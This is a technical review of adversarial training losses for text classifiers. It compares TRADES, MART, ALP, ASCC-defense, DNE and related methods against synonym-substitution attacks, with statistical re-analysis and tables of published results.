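Wang and colleagues' notation doesn't make clear whether the distances in TRADES, CLP and ALP are between logits or probabilities. They define $F$ as the model's logits and use it in all the formulas, but in MART they take the logarithm of $F$ and subtract $F$ from 1, which makes sense only for probabilities. The distances are most likely between logits, since the paper describes ATFL as using "logit similarity". If they were between probabilities, the penalty could never exceed 1.41 times $\lambda$ and would be much weaker for confident predictions.

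### The weights

For ATFL, Wang and colleagues state that $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ were both 0.5 in all experiments. They do not give separate values of $\lambda$ for TRADES, MART or CLP, but the slides list 0.5 for the experiments as a whole, so the other losses probably used it too.

If so, ALP was the only consistency loss run at a weight that had worked on images. Kannan and colleagues had used an ALP weight of 0.5 on photographs of house numbers and 1 on handwritten digits, and found no benefit from weights above 2 on the house numbers. Zhang and colleagues recommended weights between 1 and 10 for TRADES, and the usual MART weight on CIFAR-10 was 5. The weights are not directly comparable for TRADES, because a logit distance and a KL divergence have different scales. For MART the formula is the same, so the weight would be a tenth of the usual one.

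Wang and colleagues did vary the weights of ATFL, using the CNN. These are its accuracies under PWWS, with the other weight fixed at 0.5:

| Weight varied | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\alpha$ (share of clean cross-entropy) | 86.5% | 85.5% | 88.0% | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| $\lambda$ (weight on logit distance) | 85.5% | 86.0% | 88.0% | 85.5% | 87.0% |

They concluded that the weights have little effect. But with $\alpha = 1$, the ATFL formula is exactly the TRADES formula that they ran, and TRADES had 33.5% accuracy on the same network and attack. If both used the same $\lambda$, accuracy is still 86% when the adversarial cross-entropy has a weight of only 0.1, then drops by more than 50 points at a weight of zero, which is outside the range they tested. With $\lambda = 0$ and $\alpha = 0.5$, the formula is standard adversarial training, which had 77.0% accuracy, so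 even a weight of 0.1 on the logit distance seems to have added 8.5 points.

They published no such series for TRADES, MART or CLP, so the experiment appears to have tested each loss at a single, untuned setting.

### How much 200 texts can show

An accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ randomly chosen texts has a standard error of $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. For the CNN with standard adversarial training under PWWS, this is

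$$\sqrt{0.77 \times 0.23 / 200} = 0.030$$

or 3.0 percentage points. Another sample of 200 texts could easily have given 74% or 80%. The error in a difference between two accuracies is larger, because both contribute to it. If the two samples were independent, the differences from standard adversarial training on this network would be:

| Loss | Difference from standard | Standard error | Difference divided by error |
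|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | −43.5 points | 4.5 points | 9.7 |
| CLP | −38.5 points | 4.5 points | 8.5 |
| MMA | −6.5 points | 4.4 points | 1.5 |
| MART | −4.0 points | 4.3 points | 0.9 |
| ALP | +11.0 points | 3.8 points | 2.9 |

Chance in the choice of texts can't explain the collapse of TRADES and CLP. It could explain the deficits of MMA (1.5 standard errors) and MART (0.9), since differences of that size are common even when two methods are equally good.

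These standard errors are probably too large, because all the classifiers were tested on the same texts. MMA's deficit of 6.5 points is 13 texts out of 200. If MMA failed on 13 texts that standard training got right and matched it on the rest, the standard error of the difference would be 1.7 points. If the two methods failed on largely different texts, it would be closer to 4.4. The published totals don't distinguish between these cases.

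The deficits recur on all three networks, which is the better reason to believe in them. Under PWWS, MMA was 6.5, 6.0 and 6.5 points behind, and MART was 4.0, 4.5 and 6.0 points behind. If the networks are treated as independent, the deficits average 6.3 points for MMA and 4.8 for MART, each with a standard error of 2.3. Both losses were behind in all fifteen comparisons, but that adds less evidence than it seems to, since five similar attacks on the same texts will mostly succeed on the same ones. MMA and MART were probably a few points worse as run. ALP's advantage is convincing on the CNN but too small to establish on the Bi-LSTM.

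The paper reports no spread over repeated runs for any of these figures, and on images TRADES can vary a great deal with the random seed. An earlier version of the paper allows a rough check for the standard method. In it, Wang and colleagues trained the same kinds of network with FGPM and no logit pairing, and reported 79.5%, 84.5% and 85.5% under PWWS, compared with 77.0%, 84.0% and 86.5% in the later version. The attacks also changed between versions, since the undefended CNN had 29.0% in the earlier one and 37.5% in the later one, but the defended results agree to within 2.5 points. Variation of that size could explain part of the MMA and MART deficits but hardly any of the TRADES collapse.

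The same earlier version offers some support for ALP beyond AG's News. On Yahoo! Answers, training without pairing gave 53.5%, 62.0% and 58.5% under PWWS, and ATFL later gave 62.5%, 68.5% and 65.5%. Wang and colleagues compared the other losses only on AG's News, so there is no similar evidence for them.

The 2021 test also included no pre-trained language model, although BERT had been available since 2018. A model pre-trained on large amounts of general text may respond differently to these losses than a small CNN or LSTM. No one appears to have published a replication, on these networks or larger ones, although a partial rerun among a later paper's baselines would be easy to miss.

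## The view that discrete text needs losses of its own

Wang and colleagues took the failure of TRADES and similar losses as a sign that defending text differs intrinsically from defending images. They gave little argument for this reading, but the properties of text and some later experiments provide one. First, text is discrete, so an attacker can replace a word with another word but not with something partway between the two.

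### The argument from discreteness

An attacker on images can move the pixels in whatever direction the gradient points. An attacker on text has a short list of replacement words, and their embeddings may not lie anywhere near that direction. Suppose a word's embedding is (0, 0), its two synonyms are at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.3), and the gradient of the loss at the word is (0, 1). A ball of radius 1 around the word contains both synonyms. To first order, a move raises the loss by its dot product with the gradient:

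| Move to | Distance | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1), the worst point of the ball | 1 | 1 |
| Synonym at (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
| Synonym at (0.8, 0.3) | 0.85 | 0.3 |

Training against the whole ball prepares the model for a rise in loss more than three times as large as any the attacker can cause, at a point that doesn't correspond to any word. Rounding that point, (0, 1), to the nearest word doesn't help, because it returns the original word, which is 1 away, instead of the more harmful synonym, which is 1.06 away.

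The gap can be much larger in realistic embeddings. In 300 dimensions, two random directions are almost at right angles, with a cosine typically about $1/\sqrt{300} = 0.058$ in size. If a word had eight synonyms at a distance of 1 in random directions, the most damaging one would raise the loss by about 0.08, compared with 1 for the worst point in the ball. Real synonyms are not randomly placed, so this is only a rough guide.

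Replacing a word with a synonym can also move the input a long way in the classifier's embedding space, whereas the usual attack on CIFAR-10 changes each pixel value by at most 3% of its range. Synonym lists normally come from a separate set of counter-fitted embeddings, and the classifier's own embeddings are not constrained to keep those words close together. The gradient approximates the loss only near the current word, so it may rank distant synonyms wrongly.

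The distance between permitted inputs is a better argument for the special difficulty of text than the number of them. Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, count $(n+1)^m$ versions of a text with $m$ words and $n$ candidates for each, or about $9 \times 10^{27}$ for 40 words with four synonyms each. But stored images are discrete too. A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 colour values, and each can take up to 17 whole-number values within a radius of 8, which allows about $10^{3780}$ pictures. PGD still works on images because neighbouring colour values have nearly the same effect, so rounding its answer does little harm.

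Finally, words with nearby vectors don't always have the same meaning. In one example from Wang and colleagues, FGPM replaced "doing" with "fact", so a student was "also fact another course". Chen, Ji and Evans (2022), in *Balanced Adversarial Training*, point out that "race" and "competition" can be synonyms, but not in a phrase about the human race. A loss that trains the model to treat every listed word as equivalent will sometimes train it to ignore a real difference in meaning.

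### Moving the synonyms closer together

If the problem is that synonyms lie far apart in embedding space, a loss could bring them closer together. Yang, Wang and He (2022) proposed such a loss, Fast Triplet Metric Learning (FTML), in *Robust Textual Embedding against Word-level Adversarial Attacks*. All three also worked on the 2021 test.

They first considered comparing whole texts, by pulling each text's representation towards its synonym-swapped versions and away from other texts. Finding the right versions to compare would have required a search that grows exponentially with length, so they applied the idea to single words. For a word $w$ with synonym set $S(w)$, and a set $N$ of randomly chosen words, the FTML term is

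$$\frac{1}{|S(w)|}\sum_{w' \in S(w)} d(w,w') \;-\; \frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{u \in N} \min\big(d(w,u),\,\alpha\big) \;+\; \alpha$$

where $d$ is the straight-line distance between embeddings. The first part pulls synonyms together. The second pushes other words away until they are $\alpha$ apart, after which it stops. Training adds the average of this term over the words of a text to the ordinary clean cross-entropy, and needs no adversarial examples. In the two-synonym example, moving both synonyms halfway to the original word would reduce the rise from the best swap from 0.3 to 0.15.

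Yang and colleagues allowed up to eight synonyms per word and attacked 1,000 test texts from each of three datasets. These are the results on the IMDB film reviews, in per cent:

| Training method | CNN: clean, PWWS | LSTM: clean, PWWS | BERT: clean, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.7, 0.6 | 89.1, 0.2 | 92.4, 16.6 |
| IBP | 81.7, 75.9 | 77.6, 67.5 | not tested |
| ATFL | 85.0, 63.6 | 85.1, 72.2 | not tested |
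| SEM | 87.6, 62.2 | 86.8, 61.9 | 89.9, 72.3 |
| ASCC | 84.8, 74.0 | 84.3, 74.2 | 81.3, 65.1 |
| FTML | 88.1, 81.1 | 87.2, 79.0 | 91.3, 81.2 |

ASCC trains on harmful weighted mixtures of synonym embeddings. ATFL is the combination of FGPM and adversarial logit pairing that did best in the 2021 test. Yang and colleagues compared ATFL with FTML across three datasets, two networks and four attacks, and FTML had the higher accuracy in 23 of 24 cases. FTML also trained much faster, taking 29 minutes for one epoch of the LSTM on Yahoo! Answers, compared with 573 for ATFL.

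In a further experiment, Yang and colleagues froze the embeddings that FTML had learned and trained new classifiers on top with ordinary cross-entropy. A CNN built this way kept 79.9% accuracy under PWWS, while one built on frozen standard embeddings kept 0.9%. An LSTM that used the CNN's embeddings kept 80.2%. Almost all the protection therefore came from the table that assigns a vector to each word. Image classifiers that read pixel values directly have no such table, and a loss designed for text can exploit this difference.

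The method's difficulties are also specific to language. With $\alpha$ set to zero, FTML only pulls words together, and clean accuracy was at its lowest. Yang and colleagues attribute this to words with several meanings, which link unrelated groups of synonyms and draw them into one cluster. Another problem was that BERT splits rarer words into pieces, so those words have no single embedding to move. Adding whole words to BERT's vocabulary solved this, but accuracy under PWWS depended on how many were added. It was 64.7% with 30,000 whole words and 81.2% with 50,000.

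These results show that a loss designed for text can work very well. They don't show that image losses can't, because Yang and colleagues did not test TRADES, MART, MMA or CLP. The attacks also used the same synonym lists as the training. After training, the word "substantial" was on average only 0.0004 away from one group of its synonyms, so the classifier could hardly tell those words apart. Training would not pull in a synonym missing from the lists. The part of FTML that pulls synonyms together is itself a consistency term, so it is largely similar to TRADES and logit pairing, although it acts on embeddings instead of outputs.

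### When a model ignores too much

Chen, Ji and Evans studied the risk that a model trained to ignore synonym substitutions also ignores changes that alter the meaning. They call an adversarial example "fickle" if the true label stays the same but the model's answer changes, and "obstinate" if the true label changes but the model's answer doesn't.

They fine-tuned BERT and a related model, RoBERTa, on two sentence-pair tasks. In MNLI, the model predicts whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In QQP, it predicts whether two questions from Quora are duplicates. The synonym attack could change any number of words. The antonym attack replaced one word with its opposite, and succeeded if the model kept its original answer.

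The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, so lower is better. SAFER replaces random words with synonyms during training. A2T trains adversarially on word swaps chosen to cause errors. BAT, the remedy Chen and colleagues propose, pulls a text's representation towards that of a version with synonyms and pushes it away from that of a version with an antonym. The BAT figures are for the variant that does both in a single triplet loss.

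| Model and training | MNLI: synonym, antonym | QQP: synonym, antonym |
|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary | 36.6, 57.5 | 21.2, 44.9 |
| BERT, SAFER | 10.6, 63.3 | 4.8, 50.1 |
| BERT, A2T | 21.7, 56.5 | 14.7, 36.3 |
| BERT, BAT | 25.7, 34.3 | 15.7, 16.2 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary | 30.9, 55.9 | 18.9, 40.5 |
| RoBERTa, SAFER | 10.0, 67.2 | 4.9, 46.1 |
| RoBERTa, A2T | 19.8, 56.8 | 13.0, 42.4 |
| RoBERTa, BAT | 27.5, 33.0 | 16.9, 13.0 |

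SAFER made synonym attacks much less successful, but antonym attacks succeeded 5 to 11 points more often. BAT greatly improved resistance to antonym attacks but lost much of SAFER's protection against synonym attacks.

The trade-off did not appear clearly in every test. A2T, which is closer than SAFER to the adversarial training in the 2021 test, hardly showed it. After A2T, the success rate of antonym attacks fell on BERT and rose by only one or two points on RoBERTa. When Chen and colleagues added or removed negations instead of using antonyms, they found a trade-off on QQP but no significant one on MNLI. Some antonym swaps also leave the true label unchanged, although they chose tasks where this should be uncommon.

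Tramèr and colleagues had reported a similar trade-off for image classifiers in 2020. In both fields, the trade-off arises because the distance that defines the perturbation set doesn't match human judgements of what has changed. The problem is easier to fix in text, because a program can look up antonyms in a dictionary, while a person usually has to look at an altered image to decide whether its true label has changed.

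This work gives a good reason to design losses for text that use antonyms as well as synonyms, but it can't explain the low scores of TRADES. The 2021 test used only synonym attacks, so a model that ignored too many changes would have done well on it.

### Training on words and training on points

Altinisik and colleagues provide the most direct contrast between text and images. They fine-tuned BERT to classify film reviews and compared training on real word swaps with training on points in a small ball around the embeddings. One of their two ball methods, PGD-AT, adds the cross-entropy at the altered point to the clean cross-entropy. The other, LDS, adds a penalty on the difference between the clean and altered predictions, and uses the same difference to guide its search, as TRADES does. They then ran four word-substitution attacks. The figures are average success rates, in per cent:

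| Training method | IMDB | MR (shorter reviews) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.8 | 62.0 |
| Real swaps, three methods | 49.2 to 59.5 | 56.1 to 57.2 |
| Ball, PGD-AT | 66.2 | 60.5 |
| Ball, LDS | 71.4 | 61.5 |

On IMDB, both ball methods left the model easier to attack than ordinary training did. Altinisik and colleagues concluded that text models need training on real inputs, whereas gradient-based training gives the best results for image models.

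Two details weaken this as evidence about losses. PGD-AT has no consistency term and still gave little protection, so the failure was not specific to the TRADES-like loss. The radius was also only 0.003. Yang and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.48 between word embeddings in the base version of BERT. Synonyms are presumably closer than average, but a radius about 500 times smaller than that average is unlikely to have reached any of them.

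### Which losses need a continuous input

If discreteness explains the failures in the 2021 test, the losses that did worst should be the ones whose derivations depend most on continuity.

Zhang and colleagues' proof of the TRADES bound works for any perturbation set that includes the original input, so it covers a finite list of rewordings. Suppose a review has a score of 2 and its two permitted rewordings have scores of 1.5 and −0.5. Multiplying each of the three scores by the original's score gives 4, 3 and −1. With $\lambda = 1$ and the hinge loss $\max(0, 1-t)$, the penalties are 0, 0 and 2. The largest is above 1, as the bound requires when a rewording can change the class. With a list this short, the trainer can find the true maximum by trying every member.

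The companion theorem, which states that the bound is tight in the worst case, requires only that at least two different inputs exist, and its proof constructs a distribution on two points. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) already defines the TRADES penalty over a general set of altered inputs, though in practice it finds them with projected gradient steps.

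Wang, Zou and colleagues based MART on whether the model classifies the clean input correctly and whether it gives the altered input the same class, not on a bound that could fail for text. Both questions apply equally to a reworded review and a photograph. MART's boosted cross-entropy uses only the predicted probabilities.

CLP doesn't use a perturbation set, since it compares two unrelated clean examples. Its best image results relied on Gaussian noise, which needs a continuous input, but a trainer could add the noise to word embeddings.

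MMA is the exception, because Ding and colleagues rely on a margin that varies smoothly. The natural substitute for text is the smallest number of word swaps that makes the model misclassify it, which is always a whole number. Suppose a review's margin is two swaps, and the logit margin loss, which is positive when the model is wrong, is 0.22 on the misclassified version. An update that lowers the loss to 0.10 leaves the margin at two. Lowering it below zero doesn't increase the margin either if another pair of swaps also causes an error, and a 40-word text with four synonyms per word has 12,480 versions with exactly two swaps. The theory behind MMA assumes a single shortest change, so ties like these violate that assumption. The bisection step also fails, because the point halfway between a word and its synonym is not usually a word.

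The same paper's analysis of plain adversarial training carries over to text better. If an update lowers the highest loss that an attacker can reach with five swaps, reaching the old loss must take at least six. This argument only compares attack sizes, so it still works when the size is a whole number of swaps.

The 2021 test results don't fit this ordering. MMA, which needs continuity most, scored only a few points below plain adversarial training, although the version tested omitted the margin search. TRADES gave no protection, even though its theory doesn't require continuity.

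### Real words were already in the training

The main difficulty for this view is that Wang and colleagues trained on real synonym substitutions. In the two-synonym example, FGPM would choose the synonym at (0.8, 0.3) and never produce the point (0, 1). A mismatch between balls and words therefore cannot by itself explain why TRADES failed in their test. Long jumps and imperfect synonyms cannot explain the failure alone either. They affected every loss trained on FGPM's examples, yet plain adversarial training and ALP worked.

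A defender of Wang and colleagues' view can best reply that discreteness makes it impossible to copy the TRADES training attack to text unchanged. On images, the attack first adds a little random noise, because the KL divergence has no gradient at the clean input. In text, even the smallest permitted change replaces a whole word. If FGPM started from the clean text and used the gradient of the KL divergence, every dot product would be zero and all the synonyms would tie. Wang and colleagues used the gradient of the cross-entropy instead, which avoids the problem but is not the TRADES attack.

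The obstacle is real but fairly easy to get around. The search could begin with a random swap, or add noise to the embeddings only while computing the gradient. It could also use a second-order approximation. If a swap changes the logits by $\Delta z$, then for small changes

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x)\,\|\,p(x')\big) \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{Var}_{p(x)}(\Delta z)$$

where the variance weights each class by its clean probability. For the film review whose probabilities go from (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) to (0.4, 0.5, 0.1), this gives 0.17, compared with a true value of 0.208. One gradient per class is enough to estimate $\Delta z$ for every synonym, so AG's News would need four backward passes per round instead of one.

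This reply supports the claim that text needs its own training attack and can benefit from losses that use synonym and antonym lists, which is weaker than the claim that text and images differ intrinsically. Testing the stronger claim would require training with the original TRADES loss, at a weight near 6, and a search over real synonyms that maximises the KL divergence. If TRADES still failed where plain adversarial training on the same synonym lists succeeded, discreteness would be a much more convincing explanation.

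## The view that the modelled region was wrong, and the loss was sound

Dong, Ji and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions*, came close to testing the original TRADES loss on synonyms, and their classifiers resisted substitution well. When they used the KL term with a norm ball around the embeddings, most of the protection disappeared. On this view, a TRADES-type loss works on text as long as the training attack searches a region defined by the words' synonyms.

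### Ball, box and convex hull

Dong and colleagues required a region of embeddings to contain every permitted synonym and as little else as possible, and to be convex and continuous so that a search can follow gradients inside it. Earlier work had used a norm ball or the smallest axis-aligned box that contains the word and its synonyms. The box suits IBP, which tracks a lowest and a highest value for each number in the network. Dong and colleagues instead proposed the convex hull of the word and its synonyms.

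The example of a word at (0, 0) with synonyms at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.3) shows how much these regions differ. The ball of radius 1 has an area of $\pi$. The box is 1 wide and 0.3 high, and the hull is a triangle with the same width and height. The last two columns give the largest rise in loss that each region allows, to first order, for two different gradients:

| Region | Area | Gradient (0, 1) | Gradient (−1, 1) |
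|---|---|---|---|
| Ball | 3.14 | 1 | 1.41 |
| Box | 0.30 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Convex hull | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0 |
| The three words alone | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

With the second gradient, both synonyms lower the loss, so an attacker's best option is to keep the original word. The box still allows the loss to rise by 0.3, at the corner (0, 0.3), which takes one coordinate from the original word and the other from a synonym. The hull gives the same maximum rise as the words in both columns, because a linear function on a hull always reaches its maximum at a corner, and every corner is a real word. Real losses are curved, so a point inside the hull can still have a higher loss than any word.

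Dong and colleagues compared the regions' areas using GloVe vectors, a widely used set of pre-trained embeddings, projected onto two dimensions. On average, the hull had 29.2% of the area of the smallest box around the synonyms and 8.4% of the area of the smallest ball. The difference is greater in the full 300-dimensional space. A word and eight synonyms span at most eight dimensions, so their hull has no volume in the full space, while the box normally has some width in every dimension.

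### How ASCC-defense trains

Their method is ASCC-defense, short for "adversarial sparse convex combination". For each training text, it works as follows:

1. At each position $i$, give the original word and each of its synonyms a raw value $\hat{w}_{ij}$. A softmax turns these into weights $w_{ij}$ that add up to one, and the weighted average of the embeddings, $\hat{v}_i = \sum_j w_{ij} v_{ij}$, replaces the embedding of the original word.
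2. Compute the KL divergence from the prediction on the clean text to the prediction on the averaged embeddings.
3. Compute the entropy of the weights at each position, $H(w_i) = -\sum_j w_{ij} \log w_{ij}$. This is zero when one word has all the weight and highest when all the words share it equally.
4. Change the raw values to increase the divergence while keeping the entropy low. The search takes ten steps with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent.
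5. Update the network and the embeddings to reduce the clean cross-entropy plus 4 times the KL divergence.

With $L$ for the number of words, $v$ for the clean embeddings and $\hat{v}$ for the averaged ones, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E} \max_{\hat{w}} \Big[ -\log p_y(v) + 4\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(v)\,\|\,p(\hat{v})\big) - \frac{10}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} H(w_i) \Big]$$

The softmax keeps every point inside the hull, so the search needs no projection step. For the word with two synonyms, raw values of (0, 0, 0) give equal weights and the point (0.6, 0.1), which corresponds to no word. Raising the third value to 3 changes the weights to about (0.05, 0.05, 0.91) and moves the point to (0.77, 0.27), close to the synonym at (0.8, 0.3). The entropy falls from 1.10 to 0.37, so the penalty pushes the search towards real words without requiring it to reach one.

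The clean cross-entropy doesn't depend on the raw values, so the search maximises only the KL term minus the penalty. The penalty doesn't depend on the model's weights, so it affects only the search. The model is therefore trained on the TRADES objective with $\beta = 4$ and a different perturbation set. For the film review, the loss is $0.357 + 4 \times 0.208 = 1.19$, compared with 0.69 for the less confident model, which the attack does not affect. In this example, the less confident model has the lower TRADES loss whenever $\beta$ is above about 1.6, and 4 is well above that.

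Searching within the hull also avoids the problem of the KL gradient being zero at the clean text. Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the search always starts at least slightly away from the clean text.

On IMDB, adding the entropy penalty with a weight of 10 raised a CNN's accuracy under PWWS from 61.6% to 75.7%. Accuracy under genetic search rose only from 75.1% to 78.2%. On a second dataset, results under PWWS varied by less than two points for weights between 5 and 15.

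### The KL term in different regions

Dong and colleagues compared ASCC-defense with several alternatives on IMDB and on SNLI, which sets the same sentence-pair task as MNLI. They used the KL term in every method based on adversarial training, including the norm ball. One of these methods used the gradient to choose real word swaps, much as FGPM does. The box method trained with IBP instead. Each cell gives accuracy on clean text, under genetic search and under PWWS, in per cent:

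| Training method | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | SNLI, bag of words | SNLI, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.5, 1.0, 0.2 | 87.2, 7.0, 11.3 | 80.1, 28.8, 15.4 | 82.6, 30.2, 9.0 |
| Ball, with KL | 84.6, 20.1, 11.7 | 84.5, 36.7, 46.2 | 74.8, 35.0, 16.7 | 73.5, 33.1, 15.4 |
| Box, with IBP | 76.8, 64.7, 59.6 | 81.0, 75.0, 69.5 | 79.4, 75.0, 72.1 | 77.1, 73.7, 67.9 |
| Real swaps, with KL | 83.2, 72.5, 66.7 | 80.3, 51.2, 74.1 | 78.2, 65.6, 57.2 | 77.6, 66.7, 58.6 |
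| Hull (ASCC-defense) | 82.5, 79.0, 77.1 | 81.7, 78.2, 76.2 | 77.2, 76.3, 75.1 | 76.3, 74.5, 72.8 |

On the LSTM, replacing the ball with the hull raised accuracy by 58.9 points under genetic search and 65.4 under PWWS. These differences are too large to be due to chance, since the IMDB figures come from 1,000 texts and the SNLI figures from 9,824. They are strong evidence that a TRADES-type loss can protect a text classifier.

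These results are weaker evidence for the hull itself. Training on real swaps with the KL term already gave the LSTM 72.5% and 66.7%, so most of the improvement came from moving from the ball to the synonyms. The same is true in seven of the eight comparisons in the table. The exception is the CNN under genetic search, where the hull added 27 points to the result for real swaps. Part of the hull's advantage could also come from its search, which takes ten gradient steps, while the method with real swaps uses a linear approximation. Wang and colleagues also trained on real swaps, so a badly shaped region cannot explain why TRADES failed in their 2021 test.

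It is also unclear whether the ball was too large or too small. Dong and colleagues normalised the word vectors, tried radii from 0.1 to 1 and reported the best result. If normalising gave each vector a length of 1, a ball of radius 1 would contain every word within 60 degrees of the original. That should include most synonyms and many unrelated words, so the training would have defended against too much. If normalising instead gave each of 300 entries a variance of 1, a typical vector would have a length of about 17. The ball would then contain almost no other words, and the training would have done little to defend against word substitutions. On SNLI, the ball reduced clean accuracy by more than the hull did and gave little protection, which fits the first case better. But on IMDB it reduced clean accuracy by less than the hull did.

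ASCC-defense lowered clean accuracy by 3 to 6 points on these four networks. The drop was much larger on BERT, where clean accuracy on IMDB fell from 92.2% to 77.5%, while accuracy under genetic search rose from 16.4% to 70.2%. The defended BERT was less accurate than the defended LSTM both on clean text and under attack, so this defence cancelled the benefit of the larger model.

### What the word vectors contribute

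Another difference between ASCC-defense and the ball method makes the comparison harder to interpret. A point in the hull is a weighted average of embeddings, so each training step adjusts the vectors of the original word and all its synonyms together. The ball method adds a separate perturbation to the original embedding, so the synonyms' vectors receive no gradient from the perturbed point. The ball and box methods did best when Dong and colleagues froze the GloVe vectors.

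To see how much the vectors mattered, they took the embeddings that each method had learned, froze them, and trained new networks on top with ordinary cross-entropy. These are the accuracies on clean text and under genetic search, in per cent:

| Frozen word vectors | IMDB, LSTM | IMDB, CNN | SNLI, bag of words | SNLI, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 88.5, 7.9 | 86.4, 8.6 | 80.1, 35.8 | 82.6, 41.8 |
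| From training on real swaps | 85.3, 65.6 | 83.1, 44.7 | 79.3, 62.1 | 78.7, 62.8 |
| From ASCC-defense | 84.1, 73.4 | 84.2, 72.0 | 77.9, 69.6 | 77.8, 72.1 |

The vectors alone raised the LSTM's accuracy from 7.9% to 73.4%, and the full defence raised it to 79.0%, so the word vectors accounted for about nine tenths of the improvement. Vectors learned with an LSTM also protected a CNN, which kept 71.9% accuracy under genetic search. Yang and colleagues later found the same pattern with their triplet loss.

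The loss still matters, because its KL term changed the vectors. A model that must give similar predictions for a word and its synonyms can easily do so by moving their embeddings closer together. The gap in results between the ball and the hull may therefore reflect which vectors each method could train, as well as which points it searched. Training on the hull with frozen GloVe vectors would separate the two effects.

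Giving all synonyms the same vector works less well than ASCC-defense. When Dong and colleagues tried it on IMDB, accuracy was 71.3% both on clean text and under attack, compared with 82.5% and 79.0% for ASCC-defense. Sharing vectors this way also merges words that are connected only through a chain of synonyms, which removes differences the classifier needs.

### The Dirichlet neighbourhood ensemble

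Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Defense against Synonym Substitution-based Adversarial Attacks via Dirichlet Neighborhood Ensemble*, also trained on convex hulls, but with cross-entropy and no KL term. Their method, DNE, first draws random weights for each word and its synonyms from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces positive numbers that add up to one. The distribution's parameters control how evenly the weight is divided among the words. Values near zero nearly always put almost all the weight on a single word, while very large values give almost the plain average.

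From this random point, DNE takes three gradient steps through the hull to raise the cross-entropy, and trains on the points it visits. When it classifies a new text, it draws 16 random mixtures around the text's words and averages the predictions, giving more weight to confident ones.

Because of the averaging, the model must also handle words that are not on the original word's synonym list. Suppose the list for "film" contains "movie" but not "flick", and the list for "movie" contains "flick". If an attacker replaces "film" with "movie", DNE will draw its mixtures around "movie", and some will include "flick". Training on the hull of "film" alone would not prepare the model for those mixtures. Zhou and colleagues therefore trained on a larger hull that includes synonyms of synonyms, with lower weights for more distant words.

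These are their results for an LSTM on clean text, under PWWS and under genetic search, in per cent:

| Training method | IMDB | AG's News |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.6, 2.5, 0.2 | 92.2, 48.8, 11.9 |
| Adversarial examples added to the training data | 85.6, 35.4, 32.0 | 92.4, 85.4, 78.8 |
| Random synonyms, with averaged predictions | 88.5, 71.5, 35.5 | 92.1, 81.4, 51.9 |
| Box, with IBP | 76.8, 72.2, 64.3 | 84.0, 82.3, 77.9 |
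| DNE | 87.5, 84.0, 82.8 | 92.0, 91.2, 89.4 |

DNE reduced clean accuracy much less than ASCC-defense did. On SNLI, BERT's clean accuracy was 90.1% with DNE and 90.5% without it, while its accuracy under genetic search rose from 19.9% to 62.7% with DNE. Training BERT on hulls therefore does not inevitably cause a large loss of clean accuracy, although the two BERT experiments used different datasets.

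Zhou and colleagues also removed one part of DNE at a time, using a CNN and the IMDB validation set:

| Version | Clean | PWWS | Genetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full DNE | 86.2% | 81.4% | 75.4% |
| Hull without synonyms of synonyms | 86.1% | 67.2% | 30.4% |
| No gradient search | 87.8% | 73.6% | 40.8% |
| Only the original word's vector updated | 86.2% | 77.2% | 62.6% |
| No averaging of predictions | 85.8% | 79.6% | 66.0% |

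The fourth row is relevant to the uncertainty about ASCC-defense. This version searched the same hull but adjusted only the original word's vector, and it lost 12.8 points under genetic search. Updating the vectors together therefore helps, but most of the protection remains without it, which suggests that the region itself matters.

The second row shows that the smallest region containing the attacker's options is not always the best to train on. DNE needs the larger hull partly because it uses random mixtures at test time. ASCC-defense has no such step, so this result does not carry over to it directly.

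In another variant, the search started from a randomly chosen real word instead of a mixture, and accuracy under genetic search fell to 54.6%. This seems to conflict with the benefit of the entropy penalty, which pushes points towards real words. The softmax may explain the drop, because changing a word's raw value has an effect proportional to that word's weight. If one word has all the weight, the search can't move. Starting from a mixture and finishing near a real word avoids this problem.

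DNE supports the argument about regions but not the argument for a KL term. On the IMDB LSTM, it kept 82.8% accuracy under a genetic search that did not restrict synonyms to those that fit the context, compared with 76.7% for ASCC-defense. DNE's averaging and larger hull may account for the difference, so it doesn't show that cross-entropy is the better loss. But training on a hull clearly works without a consistency term, and Dong and colleagues did not report a version of ASCC-defense trained on adversarial cross-entropy alone. Their results therefore show that a TRADES-type loss is good enough for text, but not that it improves on plain adversarial training.

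### The same KL term in pre-trained language models

The KL term was used in language models before the 2021 papers, though mostly for a different purpose. It goes back to virtual adversarial training, which Miyato and colleagues developed for semi-supervised learning, where only some training examples have labels. The method finds a small perturbation that changes the model's prediction as much as possible, then trains the model to keep its original prediction. Because that prediction replaces the label, the method can also learn from unlabelled examples.

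Jiang, He and colleagues (2019), in *SMART*, applied the idea to fine-tuning pre-trained language models. They name both virtual adversarial training and TRADES as earlier uses of the same regulariser. They wanted better accuracy on ordinary test data, since a large model can easily overfit a small dataset. SMART sums the KL divergence in both directions, which gives $0.208 + 0.234 = 0.442$ for the film review, and weights the sum by 1, 3 or 5. A second penalty limits how much each update changes the model's predictions. On BERT, SMART raised accuracy from 63.5% to 71.2% on RTE, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, and from 84.5% to 85.6% on the similar MNLI.

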